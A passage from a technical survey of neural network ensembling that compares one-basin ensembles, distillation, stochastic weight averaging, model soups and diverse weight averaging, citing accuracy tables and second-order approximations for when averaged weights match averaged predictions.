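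$$q(\lambda) = \mathrm{Acc}\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i\Big) - \sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_i),$$

where Acc is test accuracy. The score is the average of $q$ over 50 draws, in percentage points. A score near zero means that mixed networks are about as accurate as the members, and a positive score means that they are better.

The deep ensemble of ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-100 scored −68.2, and its members averaged 73.4% accuracy, so a typical mixture was about 5% accurate.

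The measure is more demanding than a pairwise test because it covers the interior of the simplex as well as its edges. With five members, the largest proportion in a random draw averages 46%, so most mixtures are far from any single member. But the score is an average, so a small region of poor networks may barely change it. It also uses test accuracy, whereas the loss barrier uses loss.

### Four ways to build the ensemble

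The simplest way to build such an ensemble is to continue one training run. Lion and colleagues trained a network in the usual way, then kept training at a constant learning rate of 0.01, a tenth of the peak rate. They chose this rate to keep the weights within the basin. They saved a copy after each additional period as long as ordinary training, until they had five.

The second construction trains one network for a while, then splits it into copies that train separately. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-20 copies shared the first 40 epochs, then each trained for another 150 with its own data order. Frankle and colleagues had shown with their split-point test that copies that split late enough in training end up in the same basin.

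Lion and colleagues also reordered the neurons of real deep ensembles with the weight matching algorithm from *Git Re-Basin*. One version aligned every member with the same reference network, and another aligned each member with all the others at once. Reordering leaves predictions unchanged, so these ensembles are exactly as accurate as the originals.

The last construction assumes that a deep ensemble already exists and tries to recreate its members inside one basin. Each copy starts from the split point of the first network's run and trains to imitate a different member of the deep ensemble. For an image with correct class $y$, the objective for copying member $j$ is

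$$(1-\beta)\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(\sigma\big(f_j/\tau\big)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(f/\tau\big)\Big) - \beta\log \sigma(f)_y,$$

where $f_j$ and $f$ are the logits of the member and the copy, $\sigma$ is the softmax function and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Dividing the logits by $\tau = 3$ makes the probabilities less extreme, so that they carry more information about which wrong classes the member considers plausible. With $\beta = 1$ the objective is ordinary training, which gives the split copies. Lion and colleagues used $\beta = 0.2$, which puts most of the emphasis on imitation. Nothing in the objective pushes the copies towards one another; the shared start is what keeps them connected.

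### Results

The table gives the results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, with accuracies in percent.

| Ensemble | Joint connectivity | Mean member accuracy | Ensemble accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | −68.2 | 73.44 | 78.15 |
| Reordered to match one reference | −44.9 | 73.44 | 78.15 |
| Reordered to match all members | −41.0 | 73.44 | 78.15 |
| Continued run | +3.3 | – | 74.95 |
| Split copies | +0.9 | 73.53 | 75.92 |
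| Distilled copies | +0.4 | 75.33 | 77.56 |

The reordered ensembles were still far from connected. Matching networks B and C to A doesn't match B to C, and taking all the members into account at once helped only a little. According to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, merging three or more networks without retraining requires the strong form of the permutation conjecture to hold.

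Lion and colleagues conclude that reordering neurons can't recreate a deep ensemble in one basin, but their experiment supports this only for a ResNet-20 four times the standard width. In earlier work, connecting even two ResNet-20s by reordering required 32 times the standard width.

Split copies and the continued run were well connected but clearly less accurate than the deep ensemble. On CIFAR-10, where combining members adds little, the differences were small (94.43% for the deep ensemble, 94.17% for split copies and 94.00% for the continued run). On Tiny ImageNet they were larger, at 62.85%, 59.83% and 58.36% in the same order.

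Distilled copies closed most of the gap. They reached 62.61% on Tiny ImageNet, with a joint connectivity of −1.35. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, they were about as robust as the deep ensemble.

The vision transformers did less well. On CIFAR-100 the deep ensemble reached 59.88%, split copies 57.81% and distilled copies 58.70%, so distillation closed less than half of the gap between the split copies and the deep ensemble. On Tiny ImageNet the deep ensemble reached 44.05%, split copies 39.50% and distilled copies 42.31%.

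### Connectivity against diversity

Lion and colleagues also varied the split point of the ResNet-20 copies on CIFAR-100 between 5 and 140 epochs. Later splits made the copies better connected and their predictions more alike, as measured by both the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the variance of the probability given to the correct class. Ensemble accuracy fell as connectivity rose, and faster without distillation. They suggest that this trade-off is a main reason why one-basin ensembles lag behind.

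This may seem to confirm Fort and colleagues' finding that samples from around one solution lack diversity. Lion and colleagues reply that those samples came from exploration that started at a fully trained network, while their own copies separate much earlier in training. The difference between the split copies and the continued run is consistent with that explanation.

From the distilled copies, they conclude that one basin contains enough functional diversity, in principle, to match an ensemble drawn from several basins. They add that the results are less clear for vision transformers, and that their method can't replace a deep ensemble in practice because it needs one to start with.

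### How much of the gain comes from combining members

The table gives each ensemble's accuracy minus the mean accuracy of its members, in percentage points, calculated from Lion and colleagues' figures. This difference separates the benefit of combining the members from the benefit of having stronger ones. The last column is their control, a deep ensemble trained with the same distillation objective.

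| Network and data | Deep ensemble | Split copies | Distilled copies | Deep ensemble with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 1.42 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 4.71 | 2.39 | 2.23 | 3.22 |
| ResNet-20, Tiny ImageNet | 7.49 | 4.03 | 3.92 | 4.64 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 2.67 | 1.68 | 1.41 | 1.90 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 4.97 | 2.91 | 2.58 | 3.72 |
| Transformer, Tiny ImageNet | 8.48 | 4.14 | 3.85 | 5.92 |

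On CIFAR-100, distillation raised the mean accuracy of the ResNet-20 copies by 1.80 points and the accuracy of their ensemble by 1.64. On Tiny ImageNet, the increases were 2.89 and 2.78. The ensemble improved because its members did, and the gain from combining them stayed about the same, at about half of what a deep ensemble gets.

The share of members' errors that ensembling removed also barely changed between split and distilled copies. This matters because better members leave fewer errors to correct, so an unchanged gain could still mean more diversity. On CIFAR-100, the share was 9.0% for both split and distilled copies, compared with 17.7% for the deep ensemble. Matching a deep ensemble's accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence for a diverse basin than matching its gain would be.

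Lion and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. Distillation can make a network better than the one it imitates, so the improvement might have had nothing to do with other basins. They argued that distillation would then help ordinary deep ensembles too, but accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose only from 78.15% to 78.42%.

Two opposite changes produced that result. Distillation improved the members of the deep ensemble by 1.76 points, almost exactly as much as it improved the copies, but the gain from combining the members fell from 4.71 points to 3.22. The control therefore shows that in deep ensembles a loss of diversity cancels most of the improvement in individual networks. It doesn't rule out that distillation improves those networks for reasons unrelated to other basins.

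The paper's argument still has some support, because distillation removed a third of the deep ensemble's gain but almost none of the copies' gain. Imitating different networks may have given the copies new differences that made up for the loss, or the copies may already have been so similar that they had little to lose. Accuracy figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

The control is also the fairest comparison for the distilled copies, because its members are about as accurate as they are. Distilled ResNet-20 copies get 69% to 87% of the control's gain, depending on the dataset, whereas split copies get 51% to 72% of an ordinary deep ensemble's gain. Distillation therefore narrowed the relative gap, partly by making the deep ensemble less diverse.

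### Later evidence from other models

Hepburn and colleagues built their one-basin ensembles differently, but these also performed worse than ensembles trained from different initial weights. Kwok and colleagues combined each network with a perturbed copy of itself and found that the ensemble improved as the two networks' internal representations became less similar, except with vision transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-100.

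In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured diversity as the members' mean loss minus the ensemble's loss. They trained small character-level transformers and varied how much training the members shared before branching. Diversity fell along a power law as the shared part grew. They infer that ensembles of LoRA models, which share one set of pretrained weights and differ only in small trained additions, are significantly less diverse than separately trained models.

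Their results also suggest that independent training stays worthwhile at larger scale. In a family of public models that differ only in their seeds, making the model ten times larger reduces diversity by about 31% and the reducible loss that remains after ensembling by about 42%, according to the fitted curves. An ensemble can therefore remove a larger share of the total error as models grow.

Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, found a similar divide in networks that learn from synthetic tables to make predictions for new tables. Ensembles of four or eight separately pretrained networks consistently improved predictions on 30 classification datasets. Sampling weights around their members added little, as did averaging over a distribution of weights learned around one network.

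*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) makes a much more optimistic claim about a single neighbourhood, that the weights around a large pretrained model are dense with diverse specialists. Gan and Isola added random noise to the weights of a pretrained language model thousands of times, scored each version on a small set of examples from a task, and took a majority vote among the best 50. This was competitive with standard fine-tuning by reinforcement learning. Versions that improved most on one task tended to get worse on others, and this specialisation increased with model size.

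Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the improvements and also got similar ones without changing any weights. They gave each ensemble member a fixed random bias, added to the model's score for every possible next token, and kept the same selection and voting. With a 7-billion-weight model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%. Noise in the weights gave 74.7% with the same number of candidates and 80.7% with five times as many. The improvement from voting is not evidence of useful structure near the pretrained weights, though Dufour and colleagues don't rule out such structure.

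### What a decisive experiment would need

None of these later studies repeats the distillation experiment, and most still have a more basic problem. Split copies share both a basin and part of their training history, and either could explain why they make the same mistakes.

Very wide networks could help separate the effect of sharing a basin from the effect of sharing training history, since Ito and colleagues found that independently trained pairs of them connect linearly without any reordering. One could train a deep ensemble and a set of split copies at that width, check that both are jointly connected, and compare how much each improves on its members. If the deep ensemble still gained more, the split copies' shared history would explain the difference, because both ensembles would lie in one basin. Ito and colleagues tested only pairs, so their result does not establish that five such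 networks are jointly connected.

To test whether distillation recreates the functions found in other basins, one would compare each copy with the network it imitated, using images that neither saw in training. The copy should disagree with that network less than with the other members of the original deep ensemble, and the copies should disagree with one another about as much as the original members do. The networks compared would also need similar accuracy.

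Wortsman and colleagues' line of ImageNet networks comes close to such a test, because the networks at its two ends are linearly connected and complemented each other at least as well as independent networks do. The ensemble had only two members, but the search didn't need networks from other basins to guide it.

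## Choosing between averaging predictions and averaging weights

Members that share a basin are usually less diverse than networks from separate runs, but averaging their weights produces one network that needs only a single forward pass. Whether this network can replace the ensemble depends on how closely its predictions match the average of the members' predictions.

### Why the two averages agree for nearby networks

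The standard argument comes from Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*. Take one output of a network for a fixed input, such as the probability of one class, and write it as a function $f(w)$ of the weights. Let the members have weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ with mean $\bar w$, and let $\Delta_i = w_i - \bar w$ be member $i$'s deviation from the mean. Near $\bar w$, the output is approximately

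$$f(w_i) \approx f(\bar w) + \nabla f \cdot \Delta_i + \tfrac12\,\Delta_i^\top H\,\Delta_i,$$

where $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the output at $\bar w$ and $H$ is its matrix of second derivatives. The deviations sum to zero, so averaging over the members removes the gradient term:

$$\frac1n\sum_i f(w_i) - f(\bar w) \approx \frac{1}{2n}\sum_i \Delta_i^\top H\,\Delta_i.$$

The left side is the ensemble's prediction minus the averaged network's prediction, and it shrinks with the square of the distance between members. The difference between two members' predictions is about $\nabla f \cdot (\Delta_i - \Delta_j)$, which shrinks only in proportion to the distance. Nearby members can therefore disagree enough to be useful while the ensemble and the averaged network make almost the same predictions.

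In Goodfellow and colleagues' two-layer model, which predicts $w_1w_2x$, two networks can disagree with each other much more than their ensemble differs from the network with their averaged weights. At $x = 1$, networks with weights $(1.1, 1.1)$ and $(0.9, 0.9)$ predict 1.21 and 0.81, a difference of 0.40. Their ensemble predicts 1.01 and the averaged network predicts 1, a difference of 0.01. Moving both networks halfway towards their mean weights reduces their disagreement to 0.20 and the gap between the ensemble and the averaged network to 0.0025.

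If the output is linear in the weights, as in the two-weight model, $H$ is zero and the two averages coincide at any distance.

The second-order term can also be large when the members agree completely. In the two-layer model, the solutions $(2, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 2)$ both output 1, but their averaged network outputs 1.5625. The deviations are $\pm(0.75, -0.75)$, and the formula gives $-0.5625$, which is exactly the averaged prediction minus the averaged network's output.

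When a high loss barrier separates the members, they are too far apart for the expansion to be reliable. The averaged network can then be as bad as random guessing, as Garipov and colleagues found for separately trained VGG-16 networks.

### Stochastic weight averaging

Izmailov and colleagues, a group that included Garipov, came to weight averaging through Fast Geometric Ensembling (FGE), which collects copies of a network from short learning-rate cycles. They plotted the test error on a plane through three of these copies. The copies lay around the edge of a region of low error, and the average of their weights lay closer to its centre. This suggested replacing the ensemble with one network, by a method they called stochastic weight averaging (SWA):

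1. Train a network in the usual way for about 75% of the training budget.
2. Continue with a constant, fairly high learning rate, or with one that falls over a few epochs and then jumps back up.
3. After each epoch or cycle, add the current weights to a running average.
4. At the end, make one pass over the training data to compute the batch normalisation averages for the averaged weights.

The running average needs one extra copy of the weights, which adds about 10% to training memory. It adds negligible time.

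*When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) traces weight averaging to work by Ruppert in 1988 and Polyak in 1990 on averaging the steps of a noisy optimiser, and suggests that averaging reduces noise and may substitute for lowering the learning rate. In an experiment that supports this, Izmailov and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs without lowering the learning rate. The individual networks stayed at about 65% accuracy, but the average of the weights from epoch 140 onwards reached 81.7%, compared with 80.8% for ordinary training over 200 epochs.

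They explain the result with a simplified picture in which training at a constant learning rate samples weights from a normal distribution around the best point. With $d$ weights, almost every sample lies about $\sqrt d$ standard deviations from the centre, because small deviations in millions of directions add up. The mean of $k$ independent samples lies only about $\sqrt{d/k}$ away, so averaging 16 samples cuts the distance to a quarter. Weights from consecutive epochs aren't independent, so the actual reduction should be smaller.

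The table compares the test accuracy (%) of ordinary training and the FGE ensembles of Garipov and colleagues. One budget is the number of epochs that ordinary training needs.

| Network and data | Ordinary training | FGE ensemble, 1 budget | SWA, 1 budget | SWA, 1.5 budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 72.55 | 74.26 | 73.91 | 74.27 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 78.49 | 79.84 | 79.77 | 80.35 |
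| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 80.82 | 82.27 | 81.46 | 82.15 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.25 | 93.52 | 93.59 | 93.64 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-10 | 95.28 | 95.45 | 95.56 | 95.83 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 96.18 | 96.36 | 96.45 | 96.79 |

With the same training budget, SWA is slightly less accurate than the FGE ensemble on CIFAR-100 and slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10. It needs one forward pass per prediction, while the ensemble needs at least six. On ImageNet, five more epochs of training with SWA raised the accuracy of a pretrained ResNet-50 from 76.15% to 76.83%. Five epochs of FGE, starting from a network of almost the same accuracy, produced an ensemble of four networks with 76.69% accuracy.

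To see how closely SWA imitates the ensemble, Izmailov and colleagues ran FGE for 20 epochs with a ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100. Consecutive copies gave the same label to at most 87.33% of the test images, while the averaged network and the ensemble agreed on 95.26%. The average distance between predicted probabilities was 0.126 for consecutive copies and 0.079 for the averaged network and the ensemble. The second-order gap is therefore not negligible when the copies are this far apart in weight space, but it seldom changes the predicted class.

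SWA probably does more than imitate an ensemble. It often has a slightly higher training loss than ordinary training, but better test accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues attribute this to a shift between the training and test surfaces. Ordinary training stops near the edge of a wide, flat region, where a small shift can raise the error sharply. SWA's averaged weights lie nearer the centre, where a shift is less harmful.

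### Model soups

SWA averages weights from one training run. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) extended weight averaging to separate runs that fine-tune the same pretrained network. People who fine-tune a large model often try dozens of settings, keep the best result and discard the rest. A soup uses the models that would be discarded, so it needs no training beyond the search.

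A uniform soup averages the weights of all the models, and a single bad one can spoil it. The greedy recipe avoids this:

1. Sort the fine-tuned models by accuracy on held-out data.
2. Start the soup with the best one.
3. Add the next model to the average, and keep it only if held-out accuracy doesn't fall.
4. Repeat step 3 for every remaining model.

On the held-out data, the greedy soup can't be worse than the best single model.

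The main test used 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on pairs of images and captions, each fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in percent, on ImageNet and averaged over five datasets of shifted images, such as sketches and photographs of objects in unusual positions.

| Combination | ImageNet | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Weights of all 72 models (uniform soup) | 79.97 | 51.45 |
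| Predictions of all 72 models | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 |

The second and third rows are for the same models. Averaging their predictions is 1.2 points better on ImageNet, and averaging their weights is 0.7 points better on shifted images. The greedy soup contains five models and comes within 0.2 points of the 72-model ensemble in both columns, with one forward pass instead of 72. The best ensemble is 0.9 points ahead of the greedy soup on ImageNet.

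With ViT-G, a much larger image transformer, the greedy soup kept 14 of 58 models. It reached 90.94% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 90.93% for a greedy ensemble and 90.72% for the best single model. On the shifted images, the soup scored 85.02% and the ensemble 84.33%.

Wortsman and colleagues also worked out when a soup should have a lower loss than an ensemble. Take two models and move a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from one to the other. If the logits were linear along this path, the soup and the ensemble would have identical logits. If they curve, the soup's logits differ from the ensemble's by about $-\tfrac12\alpha(1-\alpha)$ times their second derivative along the path, which is the second-order gap again. Putting this into the cross-entropy loss gives

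$$L_{\text{soup}} - L_{\text{ens}} \approx \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\left(-\frac{d^2 L_{\text{soup}}}{d\alpha^2} + \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}_x \mathrm{Var}_Y\big[\Delta f_Y(x)\big]\right).$$

Here $\beta$ is a constant that rescales the logits to calibrate them, $\Delta f_Y(x)$ is the difference between the two models' logits for class $Y$, and the variance is over classes drawn from the soup's predicted probabilities.

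The first term favours the soup when the loss curves upwards along the path, as it does across a bowl-shaped basin. The second term always favours the ensemble, but it is small if the models are similar or if the soup puts nearly all the probability on one class. When the logits are exactly linear, the two terms cancel. The soup therefore does better only if the loss curves upwards more than the disagreement between the models would produce by itself, so convexity between two models is not enough.

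The approximation predicted the measured difference well, except for models fine-tuned with the highest learning rate, which had moved far from the pretrained weights. Pairs of models showed the same dependence on learning rate. At low rates, the soup and the ensemble were about equally accurate, but neither was very accurate because the models had hardly changed. At moderate rates, both were accurate. At high rates, the ensemble was more accurate than the soup but less accurate than either method was at moderate rates.

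Ensembling improves calibration, but when Wortsman and colleagues averaged the weights of 20 models that differed only in their random seeds, calibration did not improve in the same way. Their soups also brought smaller gains on text than on images. They fine-tuned 32 versions of the language model BERT on each of four text classification tasks, and the greedy soup beat the best single model on only two. With T5, another language model, it did so on all four, usually by less than one point.

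### Members that differ but stay close

Choosing members for a weight average involves a conflict, because diverse members tend to be far apart. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, put both sides of it into one formula. For squared error, the expected error of the average of $M$ networks is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{bias}^2 + \frac1M\,\text{var} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov}\right] + O(\bar\Delta^2).$$

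The expectation is over test examples. The bias is the true answer minus the mean prediction over all possible training runs. The variance measures how far a single run's prediction deviates from that mean, and the covariance measures how much two runs' predictions deviate from it together. The last term, locality, comes from the second-order expansion. $\bar\Delta^2$ is the expected squared distance between the averaged weights and the member furthest from them.

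Without the locality term, this is the usual formula for an ensemble. Suppose the variance is 1 and the covariance 0.8, as might happen for copies from one run. Averaging five members reduces the variable part of the error from 1 to $0.2 + 0.64 = 0.84$. If the covariance is 0.3, it reduces it to $0.2 + 0.24 = 0.44$. With more members, this part approaches the covariance, so having members with different errors matters more than having many similar ones. The bias doesn't change, because averaging can't remove an error shared by every run.

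The formula also predicts when weight averaging can handle a change in the data. Ramé and colleagues proved, for a simplified model of very wide networks, that the variance grows as the test inputs become less like the training inputs, and averaging helps with this kind of change. When the relation between inputs and labels changes, the bias grows instead. For example, weight averaging fails on a benchmark of handwritten digits whose colour helps predict the label in training but is misleading at test time.

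Some researchers dispute that flatness explains why averaging weights helps on shifted data. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method designed to find flat regions, does worse on such data than weight averaging.

Their own method, Diverse Weight Averaging, takes members from separate fine-tuning runs. The runs share a starting point and use moderately varied settings, so that the members stay close enough to average. They tested the two requirements on OfficeHome, a dataset with four styles of picture, by training on clip art, product images and photographs and testing on art. They compared 60 networks from separate runs with 60 copies saved during a single run. Averages of the top few networks were equally accurate for both groups, but as more networks were added, the average from separate runs gradually became more accurate than the one from a single run. With extreme settings, or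 a different starting point for the final layer in each run, the averaged network could be worse than its members.

The larger test was DomainBed, a collection of five image datasets in which each style of picture is held out for testing in turn. The table gives average accuracy in percent for a ResNet-50. In the last column, all runs started from the same new final layer, which had first been trained by itself.

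| Method | Forward passes | Random final layer | Trained final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 64.6 | 65.6 |
| Weights from one run | 1 | 66.6 | 67.1 |
| Predictions of 20 runs | 20 | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| Weights of 20 runs | 1 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Weights of 60 runs | 1 | 67.1 | 68.0 |

Averaging the weights of 20 runs did slightly worse than averaging their predictions when the runs used the random final layer, and slightly better when they used the trained one, which keeps the runs closer together. Most of these gaps are only a few tenths of a point, so the stronger result is that weight averaging did about as well with one forward pass as prediction averaging did with 20. Averaging the weights of 60 runs instead of 20 added no work at prediction time, although the 60 runs also benefited from three different splits of the data.

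Varying the training objective also helped. On the art test, averaging networks all trained with the ordinary objective gave 67.3%, while averaging a mix of networks trained with three objectives gave 68.4%.

### Matching the ensemble in every layer

The second-order argument applies only to nearby networks, yet linearly connected ones can be far apart. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, found a further reason why their averages behave like ensembles. Let $z_\ell(w)$ be the outputs of layer $\ell$ in a network with weights $w$. They call two networks A and B layerwise linearly feature connected if, for every layer and every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

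$$c\; z_\ell\big(\alpha w_A + (1-\alpha)w_B\big) = \alpha\, z_\ell(w_A) + (1-\alpha)\, z_\ell(w_B)$$

for some positive number $c$. Every layer of the mixed network then produces a rescaled mixture of what the two original networks produce there.

At the last layer, this means the averaged network's logits are proportional to the mean of the two networks' logits, so the network predicts the same class as an ensemble that averages logits, though perhaps with different confidence. If both networks classify an input correctly, any mixture of their logits does too. A mixed network can therefore be wrong only where at least one of the two is wrong. If each has an error of at most $\epsilon$, the error on the line between them is at most $2\epsilon$.

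Zhou and colleagues tested the property by measuring the angle between the two sides of the equation in each layer. The angle was close to zero in nearly all layers whenever the networks were linearly connected, either because they had split from a shared early run or because weight matching had reordered their neurons. The two networks' own activations pointed in clearly different directions, so they had not learned identical features. The property did not hold for separately trained networks whose neurons had not been reordered.

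They trace it to two conditions. The first is that ReLU treats a mixture of the two networks' inputs almost as it would treat each separately. The second concerns the weights into the next layer. Suppose that a layer of the averaged network outputs the mean of the original outputs $z_A$ and $z_B$. The next layer then receives

$$\tfrac12(W_A + W_B)\cdot\tfrac12(z_A + z_B) = \tfrac14\big(W_Az_A + W_Bz_B + W_Az_B + W_Bz_A\big).$$

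For this to equal the mean of the original inputs, $\tfrac12(W_Az_A + W_Bz_B)$, the two cross terms must add up to the same total as the other two. Rearranged, the condition is

$$(W_A - W_B)(z_A - z_B) = 0.$$

Weight matching makes the first factor small, and activation matching makes the second one small, which helps explain why both can connect separate networks.

In Ito and colleagues' very wide networks, by contrast, the cross terms vanish instead of matching the other two.

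### Fine-tuned members and the pretrained start

Most people who fine-tune a model have one pretrained checkpoint, and starting every ensemble member from it limits how diverse the members can be. In *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) measured how much this lowers ensemble accuracy. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks for several image tasks, starting either all five members from one checkpoint or each from a separately pretrained checkpoint. The table gives ensemble accuracy in percent. SUN-397 contains photographs of 397 kinds of scene, and StarSSE is their own method.

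| Pretraining and task | One checkpoint | Five checkpoints | One checkpoint, StarSSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, CIFAR-100 | 85.65 | 86.82 | 86.30 |
| Supervised, SUN-397 | 62.23 | 64.65 | 64.20 |
| Self-supervised, CIFAR-100 | 87.33 | 88.10 | 87.63 |
| Self-supervised, SUN-397 | 65.77 | 67.04 | 66.37 |

Ensembles of separately pretrained networks were better every time than ensembles fine-tuned from one checkpoint, but pretraining several networks usually takes far too much compute. The networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint had no significant loss barrier between them, so Sadrtdinov and colleagues tried to get more varied networks with Snapshot Ensembles, which raise the learning rate again after each saved copy. Small steps gave copies too similar to be useful. Large steps took the networks out of the basin, and their test accuracy fell with each cycle even though their training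 accuracy did not, because they were moving away from what they had learned in pretraining and overfitting the new task.

StarSSE fine-tunes one network normally, then trains the other members from it in parallel with a higher learning rate, so no member moves more than one cycle away from the first. In the four rows of the table, StarSSE closed 39% to 81% of the gap to using five checkpoints. But on CIFAR-10 with supervised pretraining, it was slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning from one checkpoint.

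For the same networks, averaging the weights of the ordinary members fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 was no better than using one of them, even though there was no barrier between them. If the loss is flat between members, their average is no worse than they are, but it is better only if the loss dips between them. Members from StarSSE at its best settings lay in a more bowl-shaped part of the basin. Their weight average, or soup, was about as accurate as their ensemble on normal test images and clearly better on corrupted ones.

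This result is less favourable to soups than the CLIP experiments, perhaps because of the pretraining. Wortsman and colleagues also found that soups helped a model pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet less than they helped CLIP. When Sadrtdinov and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, StarSSE with its best settings beat ordinary fine-tuning both as an ensemble and as a soup.

Mixing in the pretrained weights can also help. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (Buades and Lisani, 2026) reports results for two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained CLIP model. Fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy from 63.3% to about 78% but lowered average accuracy on three sets of shifted images from 47.2% to about 41.6%. A plain average of the two fine-tuned models' weights reached 79.0% on ImageNet and 43.6% on the shifted images, recovering only part of the loss. Model Stock, which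 mixes the two fine-tuned models with the pretrained one layer by layer, reached 79.7% and 48.9%.

Buades and Lisani instead propose a search that starts from the two models and their average, tries points nearer to and further from the pretrained weights, and keeps those that do best on a small validation set. With ImageNet images for validation, it reached 79.5% and 47.5%, slightly behind Model Stock. Validating on a fifth of the shifted images gave larger improvements on the remaining shifted images, but this requires labelled examples of the shift.

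### Averaging within runs and ensembling across them

One system can use both methods, by averaging the weights of the copies from each run and then the predictions of the separate runs.

With three training budgets on VGG-16, the FGE ensemble of Garipov and colleagues runs 66 networks per prediction. Averaging the weights of the networks from each budget would reduce this to three. The one-budget results for SWA suggest that this would lower CIFAR-100 accuracy by a few tenths of a percentage point, although averaging the three networks' predictions might recover some of the loss.

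For the ViT-G soup, Wortsman and colleagues kept a moving average of the weights within each fine-tuning run, then built soups and ensembles from those averages. A very long moving average generally gave the best single models, but a shorter one gave better soups and ensembles.

Extra ensemble members soon add too little to justify the computation. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) cites Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who saw a clear improvement with five members and little more beyond ten. It is therefore seldom worth running a few dozen networks separately if some of them can share a forward pass.

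### One larger network instead

A single larger network is also an alternative to an ensemble. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one Wide ResNet-18-4 on CIFAR-10. It used the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. The ensemble and the single network both scored 0.084 on the normal test set and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the same way.

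For each test image, they then measured how much the ensemble and the larger network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The correlation between the two gains was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about as high as one would expect between two ensembles or two single networks of equal performance. By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, the ensemble's gain in Brier score over its average member equals the variance of the members' probabilities. A larger network also tends to do better on images where the members disagree, so disagreement seems to mark images on which one small network is too weak.

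Abe and colleagues ran two further experiments to test the belief that ensembles are especially reliable on unfamiliar data. The first examined disagreement between members, which is higher on unfamiliar images, but each member is also less certain about those images. When they compared images on which the members were equally uncertain, disagreement was nearly the same for familiar and unfamiliar ones. The second tested robustness, using an earlier observation that accuracy on shifted images can be predicted closely from accuracy on ordinary ones. Ensembles followed the same relationship between the two accuracies as single networks, even when their members had different architectures.

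The choice is therefore largely a matter of computation, but ensembles are still useful. Abe and colleagues note that training one network to match an ensemble isn't always easy, while ensembling reliably improves any network one already has.

Their conclusion about robustness may not apply to fine-tuned models, which can have almost the same accuracy on ordinary images but very different accuracy on shifted ones. In the soup experiments, the two best single CLIP models were 0.5 points apart on ImageNet and 4.0 points apart on shifted images. In such cases, averaging the predictions or the weights of fine-tuned models can recover robustness that the model with the best ImageNet accuracy lacks.

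### When a lower loss doesn't help

Both kinds of averaging rely on the assumption that a lower loss means a better result, but diffusion models are an exception. At each denoising step, the network estimates the score, which is the direction in which a small change most increases the noisy image's plausibility. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* reports experiments that averaged several models' scores at every step.

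Score averaging lowered the training loss, as theory predicts, but hardly improved the images. With five models on CIFAR-10, the loss fell from 0.0284 to 0.0280, but the FID, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, worsened from 4.79 to 4.98. On photographs of faces, an ensemble of four models had an FID of 23.4, compared with 24.2 for the average model and 21.7 for the best. Generating each image with one model picked at random gave an FID of 20.4 and took no more computation per image than using a single model.

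More diversity didn't solve the problem. When each member was trained without two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, averaging lowered the FID from 9.65 to 7.13, but this was still far worse than one model trained on the full dataset.

Part of the difficulty may be that averaging scores at every step doesn't correspond to sampling from a simple combination of the models. Suppose two models describe normal distributions with mean zero and variances 1 and 4. Averaging their scores gives a normal distribution with variance 1.6, and adding noise of variance 1 raises this to 2.6. But if we add the noise to each distribution first, the variances are 2 and 5, and averaging those scores gives about 2.86. Sampling relies on the scores at different noise levels coming from a single process of adding noise, so the averaged scores don't meet its requirements.

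### When each option wins

Weight averaging is the better choice when the members' weights are close and predictions are frequent or have to be fast. Copies from the end of one run are close enough, as are models fine-tuned from one checkpoint at moderate learning rates. Weight averaging is strongest on shifted inputs, where soups of fine-tuned models have matched or beaten ensembles. A quick test on held-out data is enough to rule it out, since an average that does worse than its members usually means a loss barrier separates them.

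Averaging predictions is better for networks trained from different initial weights or different pretraining, unless the networks are wide enough to align. It is also safer when the predicted probabilities matter, because averaging weights doesn't improve calibration as averaging predictions does.

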